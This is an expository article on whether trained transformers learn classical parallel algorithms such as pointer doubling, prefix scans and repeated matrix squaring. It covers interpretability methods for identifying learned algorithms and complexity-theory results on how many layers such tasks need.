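# Predicting the algorithms transformers learn from parallel algorithm design

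## What is being predicted, and why parallel algorithms might predict it

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples, but it doesn't produce a description of how the resulting program works. So for any task a transformer has learned, it is an open question which algorithm its weights carry out.

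Computer scientists have spent decades designing algorithms for parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer is much like such a machine because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on every position of the input at once. The parallel-algorithm prediction is that a transformer trained on a task will learn a known parallel algorithm that solves the task in few enough rounds to fit its layers. If this is right, textbooks on parallel computing already describe many of the algorithms researchers should look for inside trained models.

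### How a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, and the basic design has changed little since. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

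From then on, every position has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. That result stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what to search for, the key is a label for other positions' queries to match, and the value is the content to pass on. The score between position i and position j is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where q is the query, k the key and d their length. The softmax function turns position i's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position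 i receives the weighted average of all the values. When one score far exceeds the others, nearly all the weight falls on one position, and attention behaves like a lookup in a table. A layer usually runs several of these lookups in parallel, in units called attention heads. The second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

Most language models also apply a mask, so that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. They generate text by predicting the next token, appending it to the input and running again.

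The comparison with parallel computers depends on which operations must wait for others. A recurrent network, the older design, cannot process position 50 until it has finished position 49. In a transformer layer, as Vaswani and colleagues pointed out, the number of operations that must happen one after another stays constant however long the input is. In parallel computing, this is a trade between work, the total number of operations, and depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Attention needs a lot of work, since n positions require about n² comparisons, but a transformer's depth is roughly its number of layers.

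Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The weights start random. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error of its predictions, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes all those changes together. It repeats this many thousands of times, and then the weights stay fixed. The number of layers is also fixed, because the designers chose it before training.

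### Following five references in a list

A list has six entries: E→A, C→B, A→D, F→E, D→C, B→F. The task is to start at E and follow five references. This visits E, A, D, C, B, F in order, so the answer is F.

Suppose each entry is one token and the question comes last. In the first layer, the question's position holds E, so its query can match the entry E→A and fetch A. The model can't also look up A in this layer, because a layer computes all its queries from the previous layer's output. Adding heads doesn't help, since they all use that same output. The second layer fetches D, the third C, the fourth B and the fifth F. This solution is serial, following one reference per layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it could follow at most 96 references this way.

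A model can get around this in several ways. With enough weights, it might memorise the answers to whole chains, though the table grows very fast with the length of the chain. It can also write out intermediate steps as text, its chain of thought, and run all its layers again for every token written. Or it can use more positions in parallel. The serial solution does useful computation only at the question's position and leaves six others unused through all five layers. Pointer doubling uses those positions too, so the distance covered doubles every round. Prefix computation does something similar for running totals.

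This is why parallel algorithms look like good candidates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theory that treats layers as parallel stages of computation. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that transformers and a standard theoretical model of parallel computing can imitate each other, within limits on size, with the number of layers roughly proportional to the number of rounds in the parallel model.

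A parallel algorithm isn't always available, though. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a masked transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence unless its vectors grow as a power of the input length. It also gives a task that an unmasked transformer solves with exponentially fewer layers than a masked one, so the difficulty of a chain can depend on which positions can attend to which.

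### Three claims of rising strength

People who find the prediction plausible may have quite different things in mind, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest version is a capacity claim, that depth sets the largest problem a model can solve reliably and that this size grows with depth at the rate given by the parallel algorithm. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers to follow chains of up to 16 hops, where each hop is one lookup. Four-layer models handled up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. A serial solution would have gained one hop per layer, so the doubling is strong evidence against one.

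A mechanism claim is the stronger claim that the trained model carries out the named algorithm internally. Capacity that doubles with each added layer makes this more likely but doesn't establish it. Sanford and colleagues found attention patterns that resemble pointer doubling, but describe this evidence as suggestive and "not conclusive". They also found a six-layer model that had enough depth for doubling but apparently didn't use it. The model had seen only 1,000 training examples and did fairly well on three-hop chains, and its attention patterns suggest that it made three single hops in three successive layers.

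The most ambitious version of the claim is that one can predict when in training, or at what model size, an ability will appear. The obvious way to predict the size is to extend the capacity curve. If six layers reach 16 hops, seven should reach 32, provided that the seven-layer model learns the same algorithm. Timing is harder to predict because a count of rounds can't be used to estimate how long gradient descent will take.

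The closest thing to a timing result so far comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained models on a state-tracking task, working out the order of a few objects after a series of shuffles, and each model learned one of two algorithms. The pattern of a model's early mistakes showed which one it would learn. This is useful, but it only works once training has started, and before then the choice of algorithm looked largely random.

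### What weights can express and what training finds

Most theorems about transformers are about expressibility, meaning they state that some setting of the weights solves a task. They usually prove it by writing those weights down. Gradient descent instead starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error, so it may end up with entirely different ones.

The forum post *What transformers learn when they solve majority* gives about the simplest example. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s. An existing proof shows that one layer can solve it with the query and key weights set to zero. Every position then attends equally to all positions, the average gives the share of 1s, and a final step compares that share with one half. The post describes one-layer models in which each token's vector is a single number, so two numbers fully describe the attention.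 Across ten training runs with standard softmax attention, none came near the solution in the proof. In all of them, 1s attended mainly to 1s and 0s to 0s. After training only on strings of length 11, the models were fully accurate at length 301. These runs used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent on the same model did no better than guessing, even though the model has weights that solve the task.

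Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a much larger gap for a task similar to the list of references. The model must apply k reorderings given in the input, alternating with k hidden ones that it has to learn from examples. A doubling construction can express the answer in about log₂ k + 1 layers. But if the training examples all have the full length k, any learner in a broad class used as a stand-in for gradient descent needs either exponentially many examples or exponential computing time in k. If the training data also includes shorter chains, gradient descent learns the same task with the same architecture from a number of examples that grows only as a power of k.

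Expressibility results therefore predict what transformers cannot learn better than what they will learn. An impossibility theorem shows that no setting of the weights can solve a task, so training cannot solve it either. A theorem that a solution exists leaves open whether training will find it. For example, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives an exact construction for searching graphs, in which each added layer doubles how far the search looks ahead, but notes that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics, which are rules that correlate with the right answer on the training data but fail on other inputs.

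### How researchers identify a learned algorithm

Four methods do most of the work, and the list of references shows what each can establish.

Probing means training a simple classifier to read some quantity off the model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way. If the model follows the list serially, a probe at the question's position should find A after the first layer, D after the second, then C, B and F. If the model uses a parallel algorithm, some of those letters should never appear there. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

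Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. For example, changing the entry D→C to D→E makes the walk from E end at D instead of F. The experimenter runs the model on the changed list but overwrites the activations at the question's position with those from the original run. In a purely serial model, doing this after the second layer makes no difference, because both runs have reached D by then. Doing it after the third layer replaces the changed run's E with C, which changes the answer back to F. Li and colleagues score such tests on a scale where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

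Attention maps show how much weight each position places on every other position in each layer. They are easy to read, and in a model that does clean lookups they can look a lot like a diagram of the algorithm. But they only record where information came from, and later layers may not use it.

The last method is to test the model on inputs longer or more unusual than those in training, where the candidate algorithms should give different answers.

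Li and colleagues combined these methods by first working out how each of four candidate algorithms would appear under patching and probing. For example, the share of sequences whose final state a probe can read should rise linearly with depth if the solution is serial, but double at each layer if the algorithm merges neighbouring stretches. They found no sign of the serial solution. They also stress that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm.

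High accuracy on ordinary test data is weak evidence of which algorithm a transformer has learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to tell which vertices of a random 20-vertex graph have a path between them. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got the whole answer right on a graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains. Lack of depth probably doesn't explain the failure, since the longest path in those chains has nine steps and Ye and colleagues proved that two layers of a simplified transformer can handle paths of up to nine steps. They argue that the models had learned to rely on how many edges each vertex has, which is a good guide in random graphs but useless in chains.

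Two models with perfect scores can still work differently inside. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to sort 16 numbers, varying only the random starting weights, and all of them sorted perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models sorted as well as before, while the accuracy of the rest fell to roughly zero. The models that didn't need this layer failed on runs of consecutive integers, which random lists of 16 almost never contain, and on longer lists, where small gaps between the numbers become common.

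Examining a model's layers can rule out a serial algorithm without showing what the model does instead. The LessWrong post *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer* compares two eight-layer models that combine six rotations and flips of a triangle, both with about 100% accuracy. In one, the intermediate results appeared one after another through the layers, and erasing them at the layer where the next step needed them ruined the answer. In the other, no intermediate result could be detected above chance, and the answer began to emerge around the third layer, too early for six dependent steps. The post concludes that this second model had memorised a table of 46,656 answers. It may have, but a parallel algorithm that merges the six moves in pairs also takes three rounds, so the early answer is consistent with either.

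Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this worry on tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every possible explanation. They tried only two candidate algorithms, incompatible with each other, and both passed the standard intervention test with a perfect score, each at several different places in the same network. This is a reason to be wary of claiming to have found *the* algorithm a model has learned. It is also close to a worst case, because XOR has only four possible inputs and hardly any intermediate results to check. A task with long chains and millions of possible lists gives a wrong candidate many more chances to fail.

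## How doubling and prefix computation turn many steps into few

To find a parallel algorithm inside a trained model, a researcher has to know which intermediate results the algorithm produces and in which round. Most of the candidate algorithms come from three classical techniques, each simple enough to work through by hand: pointer doubling for chains, prefix computation for running results, and repeated squaring of a matrix for paths in graphs.

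### Pointer doubling

A list has eight items, A to H. Each item stores only the name of the next one, except H, which is last and points to itself. A single processor starting at A needs seven steps to find the end. Pointer doubling gives every item its own processor. In each round, every processor looks up the item its own item points to and copies that item's pointer, replacing the old one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
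|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | H |
| After round 1 | C | D | E | F | G | H | H | H |
| After round 2 | E | F | G | H | H | H | H | H |
| After round 3 | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H |

A starts out pointing to B, and B points to C. In round 1 A copies B's pointer, so A now points to C. In round 2 A copies C's pointer, which moved to E in round 1. The number of links each pointer spans doubles each round, from one to two, four and eight, so a list of a million items needs 20 rounds.

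*Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) describes pointer doubling for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 processors. Hillis and Steele had first expected linked lists to be useless on such a machine, because a program generally can't find the address of the ninth item without following the eight pointers before it. With pointer doubling, the machine still follows all eight pointers, but different processors follow different ones at the same time.

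Wyllie's Cornell doctoral thesis, *The Complexity of Parallel Computations* (1979), used doubling to rank a list, which means finding each item's place in it. Eppstein and Galil (1988) give the steps in *Parallel Algorithmic Techniques for Combinatorial Computation*. Every item starts with the number 1 and a pointer to the item before it. In each round, it adds its target's number to its own and then replaces its pointer with its target's pointer. In the list A, B, C, D, E, for example, E adds D's 1 in round 1, so it has 2 and points to C. By then C also has 2 and points to A, so after round 2 E has 4 and points to A. In round 3 it adds A's 1 and gets 5, its place in the list.

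The method is fast but performs more operations than necessary. After round 1 the list has split into two interleaved lists of four, and after round 2 into four lists of two, so each round still processes about eight items. For n items, the method takes roughly n log₂ n operations, while a single processor walking down the list would need about n.

### Running totals in three rounds

Prefix computation, or a scan, takes a sequence and returns the combined result of its first item, its first two, its first three and so on. With addition, these are running totals. One processor can find the running totals of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 with seven additions, but each addition after the first uses the result of the one before, so they must be done in order.

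Hillis and Steele's method needs three rounds. Every position adds the number one place to its left in round 1, two places to its left in round 2, and four places to its left in round 3. Positions with nothing that far to the left stay as they are.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
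| After round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

Each position holds the total of a window that ends at that position, and the window doubles each round, from one number to two, four and eight. The three rounds take 7, 6 and 4 additions, for a total of 17, compared with 7 when the numbers are added in series. Hillis and Steele arrived at the method by noticing that most of a parallel machine's processors sit idle while it computes a single grand total, and that these processors can compute all the other totals in the same time.

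This is a form of pointer doubling with the same pattern of connections. In a linked list, finding an item's partner means following a pointer, but in an array the partner can be calculated from the item's index, so that position 7 is paired with position 5.

Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* gives a method that uses fewer additions without using more rounds. It splits the eight numbers into halves and finds the running totals within each, which are 3, 4, 8, 9 and 5, 14, 16, 22. Then it adds 9, the last total on the left, to all four totals on the right. The method solves each half the same way, in two rounds and four additions, so the full computation takes three rounds and 12 additions.

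With a fourth round, 11 additions are enough. This version first adds neighbours in pairs, giving 4, 5, 14, 8, and then finds the running totals of those sums, 4, 9, 23, 31, which are the answers for the even positions. Positions 3, 5 and 7 each need one more addition.

Blelloch's scan, set out in full in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), takes this further. An upward sweep adds pairs of numbers, then pairs of those sums, until it reaches the total. A downward sweep then gives each part of the sequence the total of everything to its left. On eight numbers, each sweep takes seven operations over three rounds, and the saving becomes clear only on longer sequences.

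| Method | Rounds, 8 numbers | Operations, 8 numbers | Rounds, 1,024 numbers | Operations, 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 7 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Hillis and Steele | 3 | 17 | 10 | 9,217 |
| Ladner and Fischer, fewest rounds | 3 | 12 | 10 | 3,487 |
| Ladner and Fischer, one extra round | 4 | 11 | 11 | 2,695 |
| Blelloch | 6 | 14 | 20 | 2,046 |

The table sets each method's depth, in rounds, against its work, in operations. Blelloch and Maggs (1996), in *Parallel Algorithms*, define depth more exactly as the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. Snir's theorem limits how far both depth and work can be reduced, because their sum must be at least 2n − 2 for any scan of n values that combines two at a time. Zhu, Cheng and Graham give a new proof of it in *On the Construction of Zero-Deficiency Parallel Prefix Circuits with Minimum Depth*.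 For eight numbers the minimum sum is 14, which the serial method meets exactly. Each round saved relative to the serial method therefore requires at least one extra operation, and the number of extra operations rises steeply near the smallest possible number of rounds.

The fastest version depends on the number of processors. Eppstein and Galil prove Brent's theorem that an algorithm with depth t and work q takes at most t + (q − t)/p steps on p processors. For 1,024 numbers and 16 processors, this bound is about 585 steps for Hillis and Steele's method and 147 for Blelloch's. With 1,023 processors, Hillis and Steele's method is faster, because both methods can finish each round in one step and it needs 10 rounds while Blelloch's needs 20.

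### Why the grouping must not matter

The serial method computes ((3 + 1) + 4) + 1, while Ladner and Fischer's computes (3 + 1) + (4 + 1). The results agree because addition is associative, so the grouping doesn't matter. Subtraction isn't associative, since (9 − 4) − 1 is 4 but 9 − (4 − 1) is 6. Yau and colleagues note that Blelloch's scan still returns a definite answer for a non-associative operation, but it may differ from the step-by-step result.

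None of these methods swaps the items, so they work even when order matters. This makes scans useful for state tracking. Suppose a lamp receives the commands "on", "off" and "toggle". Each command is a small table that gives the new state for each possible old state, and merging two commands gives another table of the same size. The order matters here because "on" followed by "toggle" always leaves the lamp off, while "toggle" followed by "on" always leaves it on.

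For the sequence "on, toggle, toggle, toggle", one processor merges the first two commands into "always off" in round 1, while another merges the last two into "no change". The second merge doesn't depend on whether the lamp is on before those two commands. Round 2 merges the two results, and the lamp ends up off.

Hillis and Steele apply the same idea to splitting a program's text into words and symbols, using a machine with nine states. Each merge takes nine lookups, one for each possible starting state, whereas a serial program would need only one.

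Any step-by-step process can be treated this way, because composing functions is always associative, but the merged function has to stay small. "Double and add 3" followed by "double and add 1" is "multiply by 4 and add 7", which still takes only two numbers to describe. Yau and colleagues show that the updates in many recent recurrent networks have this form. By contrast, merging ten copies of "square and add 1" gives a formula that contains x to the power 1,024. For a process like that, merging soon takes more computation than running the steps one at a time.

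### Reachability by repeated squaring

An item in a list has one successor, but a vertex in a graph may have several, so an adjacency matrix replaces the single pointer. The matrix has a row and a column for every vertex, and the entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge leads from i to j, and 0 otherwise. Squaring the matrix and replacing every non-zero entry with 1 puts a 1 in row i and column j if a two-edge path leads from i to j through some vertex k. Squaring the result in the same way marks the pairs connected by four-edge paths.

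That leaves out paths of three edges. The remedy is to give every vertex an edge to itself before the first squaring, so that a short path can use up its spare steps by standing still. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write the rule as

Bₗ₊₁(i, j) = 1 if, for some k, Bₗ(i, k) = 1 and Bₗ(k, j) = 1,

where B₀ is the adjacency matrix with these self-loops. Bₗ then covers every path of up to 2ˡ edges. Since a shortest path in a graph with n vertices has at most n − 1 edges, log₂ n squarings (rounded up) are enough.

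In a graph with self-loops and the edges A→B, B→C, B→D, D→E and E→F, A's row starts as {A, B}. The first squaring adds everything in B's row, giving {A, B, C, D}. By then D's row is {D, E, F}, so the second squaring adds E and F to A's row, which is then complete. Pointer doubling is the special case in which every row contains a single 1.

Squaring adds much more work than a scan does to reduce depth. On 64 vertices it takes six squarings, each checking 64³ = 262,144 combinations of i, k and j, or about 1.6 million in total. An ordinary search from one vertex reads each of the matrix's 4,096 entries at most once, but it may need 63 rounds if it advances one edge per round.

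### One round as one attention layer

The earlier example of a chain was the list E→A, C→B, A→D, F→E, D→C, B→F, with one token per entry and a question that asked for the fifth step from E. The serial solution took five layers. To carry out a round of doubling in one layer, each entry's position needs a fixed name, the letter before the arrow, and a current pointer, which starts as the letter after it. The attention head then uses them as follows:

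- The query holds the position's current pointer.
- The key holds the position's name.
- The value holds the position's current pointer.

In the first layer, the query at the entry E→A is A. It matches the key of the entry A→D and fetches the value D, so the pointer at E's position now covers two steps. The other entries do the same in this layer, so the pointer at the entry D→C now leads to B. In the second layer, the query at E's position is D. It matches the key of that entry and fetches B, so E's pointer now covers four steps.

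The question asks for five steps, which is four plus one. In the first layer, the question's position looks up E and gets A, one step along. It stays put in the second layer, while the pointers at the entries grow to four steps. In the third layer, it looks up A, whose pointer now leads to F, the answer. The same method works for any number of steps. In binary, 5 is 101, and the question's position jumps in each layer whose digit is 1, counting from the right. Twelve layers would cover chains of up to 4,095 steps.

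A layer can only add to the residual stream, so it has to subtract the old pointer or write the new one to another part of the vector. Merrill and Sabharwal call this memory management. It needs particular care in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and would otherwise mix up results from different passes.

The example also relied on each token containing a whole entry. If E and A are separate tokens, the position holding A has no record of the E before it, so the model needs a setup layer to copy each token to the next position. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs such a layer. Each position attends to its predecessor and writes the result to a separate block of its vector, so the two tokens don't mix. Softmax never puts all the weight on one position, which makes the copy slightly smaller than the original, but large enough query and key weights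 make the difference arbitrarily small.

Sometimes the model also has to compute the pointers. In Sanford and colleagues' task, each position points to whatever followed the previous occurrence of its own letter. In the string baebcabebdea, the final a points to the b that follows the previous a, and that b points to the c that follows the previous b. One layer copies the preceding letter into each position, and another matches each letter with those copies to find the first pointers. Doubling can start only after that.

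All the pointers in that task lead backwards, which suits a model with a causal mask. But in the six-entry list, a causal mask would block three of the six first-round lookups. For example, the entry E→A comes first, so it couldn't attend to A→D.

A round of Hillis and Steele's scan is similar, except that the query holds a calculated position, such as "four places to my left", and the value holds the result for that position's window. The feed-forward network then merges this value with the current position's own result. This assumes a position encoding from which the model can calculate such distances.

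For reachability, each vertex's position can store a set of vertices instead of a pointer. The query then matches the keys of all the vertices in the set equally well, so attention averages their sets, and the feed-forward network turns every non-zero entry of the average into a 1.

### The fewest rounds should win

Brent's theorem shows why designers of parallel machines cared about work, because extra operations take extra time on a machine with 16 processors. A transformer mostly performs the extra operations anyway. On 1,024 tokens, an unmasked attention head computes about a million scores in every layer, whichever algorithm the weights implement, and Hillis and Steele's scan uses at most 1,023 of them in any round. It therefore hardly matters that their scan takes 9,217 operations when another takes 2,046. The number of rounds matters more, because at one round per layer a 16-layer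 model has room for their 10-round scan but not for the other, which needs 20.

This sharpens the parallel-algorithm prediction: among the known algorithms for a task, a transformer should learn the one with the fewest rounds, even if it does more total work than another. One can test this inside a model by counting the positions that compute something new in each round. With eight positions, two do so in round 2 of Blelloch's upward sweep, compared with six in round 2 of Hillis and Steele's scan.

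But the number of rounds doesn't always identify a single algorithm. Ladner and Fischer's fastest version takes three rounds on eight numbers, as Hillis and Steele's method does. Its drawback in hardware is that half the positions must read the same value in the last round, but attention allows this without extra computation. A probe could still tell the two methods apart, because their intermediate values differ. After round 2, position 6 in the example holds 19 (the total of four numbers) under Hillis and Steele's method, but 14 (the total of two) under Ladner and Fischer's.

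Attention can also do more in one round than the textbook machine, which combines two values at a time. A masked head that attends equally to everything so far averages the numbers it sees, and multiplying that average by how many there are gives the running total in a single layer. We therefore shouldn't expect a transformer to learn a three-round scan for plain addition. A learned scan is more plausible for operations like the lamp commands, where order matters and averaging would discard it.

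A scan's window could grow fourfold per layer instead of doubling. The positions to read are known in advance, so three heads could fetch three neighbouring windows at once, and the feed-forward network could merge them with the position's own. When following a chain, the distance covered can at most double per layer, even with extra heads. If every stored pointer covers at most d steps, a lookup can reach an entry at most d steps away and read a pointer that covers at most d more. Doubling per layer is therefore a firmer prediction for following chains than for tracking state.

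The model can also do extra work without added computation only while that work fits into the positions and vectors it already has. Storing a set of vertices at each position takes one slot per vertex, which is practical for 64 vertices in a model whose vectors have 512 numbers, but not for thousands. To handle graphs of any size with vectors of fixed length, Merrill and Sabharwal use a separate position for each pair of vertices and add n³ blank tokens, one for every combination of i, k and j. A graph with 64 vertices needs 262,144 blank tokens, and a single head comparing all of them with each other would compute about 69 billion scores per layer. The argument that extra work adds no computation is therefore much weaker for large graphs than for lists and sequences.

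## What theory proves about the number of layers needed

When a transformer follows a chain by storing pointers, each layer can at most double the distance the pointers cover. A method that doesn't store pointers might need fewer layers. Ruling this out requires theorems about every algorithm that fits into a given number of layers. Some of these theorems compare a transformer with a cluster of computers and limit how much information its positions can exchange. Others compare it with a logic circuit and limit what a layer can compute.

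### A transformer as a cluster of small machines

Massively Parallel Computation, or MPC, is a theoretical model of the clusters that process data too large for one computer. The input is n words, each long enough to hold a number about as large as n, and is split among the machines. Each machine's memory holds only about n^δ words, where δ is less than 1. For example, if n is a million and δ is 0.5, each machine can hold about 1,000 words. In each round, every machine computes on the contents of its memory, and then all the machines send messages at the same time. No machine may send or receive more words than its memory can hold. The model counts only the number of rounds, not the computation inside each machine.

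Each position in a transformer corresponds to a machine in the massively parallel computation (MPC) model, the position's vector to the machine's memory, and attention to sending messages between machines. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate any deterministic MPC algorithm with R rounds.

The hard part of the proof is delivering the messages. A position may have to receive several in the same round, but attention returns only a weighted average of the vectors it reads. If machines 7 and 12 both send messages to machine 3, position 3 gets the average of two vectors, and it can't separate the messages if they occupy the same part of the vector. Each sender therefore writes many copies of its message into different parts of its vector, spread out so that enough copies don't overlap with other messages.

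To hold these copies, the transformer needs vectors whose length grows as n^(4δ) log n when each machine has n^δ words of memory. With a million input words, and ignoring constant factors, machines that hold four words each (δ = 0.1) need vectors of about 5,000 numbers, and machines that hold 16 words each (δ = 0.2) need vectors of more than a million, which is longer than the input. At that length the theorem is trivial, because one position could store the entire input, and the proof allows the feed-forward network to compute any function of a single position's vector. The theorem is informative only when δ is below one quarter.

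Sanford and colleagues also proved a converse, that MPC machines can simulate a transformer with L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. One machine per token computes that token's query, key and value, and one machine per pair of tokens computes the pair's attention score. Other machines add up the weighted values in stages, because N vectors don't fit into one machine's memory. If the vector length times the number of heads is N^0.3 and each machine holds N^0.5 words, a machine can add about N^0.2 vectors at a time, so the sum takes about five stages. The simulation uses about N² machines because there are N² pairs of tokens.

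### Connectivity in about log D layers

The diameter D of a connected graph is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between any two of its vertices. Repeated squaring would find every connection in log₂ D rounds, rounded up. But it stores a row for each vertex, and a row can have an entry for every vertex in the graph, which is too many for a small machine. Behnezhad and colleagues found a more complicated MPC algorithm that avoids this, and Coy and Czumaj removed its reliance on random numbers. The resulting algorithm still needs only on the order of log D rounds.

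By the first simulation theorem, a transformer can therefore find the connected components of any graph using on the order of log D layers. The length of its vectors needs to grow only as N^ε, where ε can be any positive number.

This speed depends on every position being able to read from every other. Graph neural networks pass messages only along the graph's edges. Sanford and colleagues use a theorem by Loukas to show that, for such a network to decide connectivity, its depth times the square root of its vector length must grow roughly as N^(1/4) or faster. Similarly, to follow a chain of k references through a string of N letters, a recurrent network needs either k layers or vectors whose length grows at least as fast as N/k⁶.

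The best evidence that a transformer can't do better than log D is the one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture. An MPC algorithm receives either one ring of N vertices or two separate rings of N/2 vertices each, and has to tell which. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so short stretches of the graph look the same. The conjecture is that this takes at least on the order of log N rounds, even with far more machines than the input requires, as long as each machine's memory is much smaller than the input.

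The lower bound for transformers follows from the second simulation theorem. A transformer that decides connectivity can distinguish one ring from two, since only the single ring is connected. If it had far fewer than log N layers, the machines could simulate it in far fewer than log N rounds, which would contradict the conjecture. Sanford and colleagues show that for graphs whose diameter D is at least N^ε, the depth must be at least on the order of log D if the vector length times the number of heads grows no faster than D^(1−ε). The same reasoning gives a lower bound of order log k for following k references, which matches their construction with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers.

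These conditions limit how well the bound can predict what a trained model will do. The bound doesn't cover graphs with many vertices but a small diameter, such as many random graphs. It also leaves the constant open, so it's equally consistent with a reach that doubles with each layer and one that grows tenfold. And it applies only when the vectors are much shorter than the input. Sanford and colleagues' experiments used strings of 100 letters, while even the original transformer had vectors of 512 numbers. For inputs this short, the theorem doesn't exclude a single-layer solution, though one is implausible because its feed-forward network would have to do nearly all the computation.

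### A transformer as a circuit

The cluster model puts no limit on what each position can compute from its own vector, but circuit theory counts that computation too. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some fixed number of its inputs are 1. In all three classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n.

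| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Threshold gates with any number of inputs | Constant | Deciding whether most bits are 1s |
| NC1 | AND and OR gates with two inputs, and NOT gates | Order of log n | Evaluating a logical formula |
| TC1 | Threshold gates with any number of inputs | Order of log n | Reachability in a directed graph |

Two other classes, L and NL, limit memory instead of depth. L contains the problems, such as undirected connectivity, that one processor can solve with working memory of order log n bits, enough to store a fixed number of positions in the input. NL also lets the processor guess, and the answer is yes if any series of guesses leads to a yes. Directed reachability is in NL because the processor can guess each next vertex on the path, remembering only its current vertex and the number of steps taken. In the order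 TC0, NC1, L, NL, TC1, each class contains the one before it.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided its numbers have on the order of log n bits. Attention mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and threshold circuits can do both in constant depth. So a 32-layer transformer corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve reachability on graphs of every size or track state in every finite-state system. Longer vectors or additional blank tokens don't help unless the vector length or the number of blank tokens grows faster than any fixed power of n. Chain of thought doesn't help either if the number of written steps grows only as log n. Letting the number of layers grow as log n is enough for both tasks.

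The construction for reachability uses 17 layers for setup, 15 of them to work out which vertices each token stands for. Each squaring then takes two layers, one to check every combination of i, k and j and one to collect the results. A final layer reads out the answer. A graph with n vertices takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ squarings, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Rounding up adds less than 1 to the logarithm, so d layers are enough for any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) vertices.

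The language model OLMo 7B has 32 layers, and the formula gives a limit of 2⁶ = 64 vertices for that depth. Counting the layers exactly gives 128, since seven squarings need 18 + 14 = 32 layers. Every two additional layers double the limit, so 80 layers give 2.1 billion vertices, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded.

In practice, the number of tokens would become the limit long before the number of layers. The construction needs n³ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. It also mixes masked and unmasked attention heads, whereas most language models have only masked ones. The formula describes only one construction, so it isn't an upper limit on what 32 layers can do. For example, Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer handles paths of up to 3^L steps with L layers.

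Some problems that a single processor can solve in a reasonable time seem to have no fast parallel algorithm. One example is computing the output of a circuit whose description is part of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer can't solve these problems even if its depth grows as a power of log n, unless every problem with an efficient serial algorithm also has a fast parallel one. For such tasks there is probably no fast parallel algorithm for a model to learn, so parallel algorithm design is of little use for predicting what it will learn.

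### Sorting graph tasks by depth and width

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) used the link with MPC to classify common graph problems. The table gives the growth in depth and vector length that is sufficient for each family of problems, where N is the total number of vertices and edges in the graph.

| Family | Tasks | Depth | Vector length |
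|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting vertices or edges, checking whether an edge exists | 1 layer | log N |
| Parallelizable | Undirected connectivity, finding cycles, minimum spanning forest | log N | N^ε for most tasks |
| Search | Directed reachability, shortest path, diameter | log N | N^(1/2+ε) |

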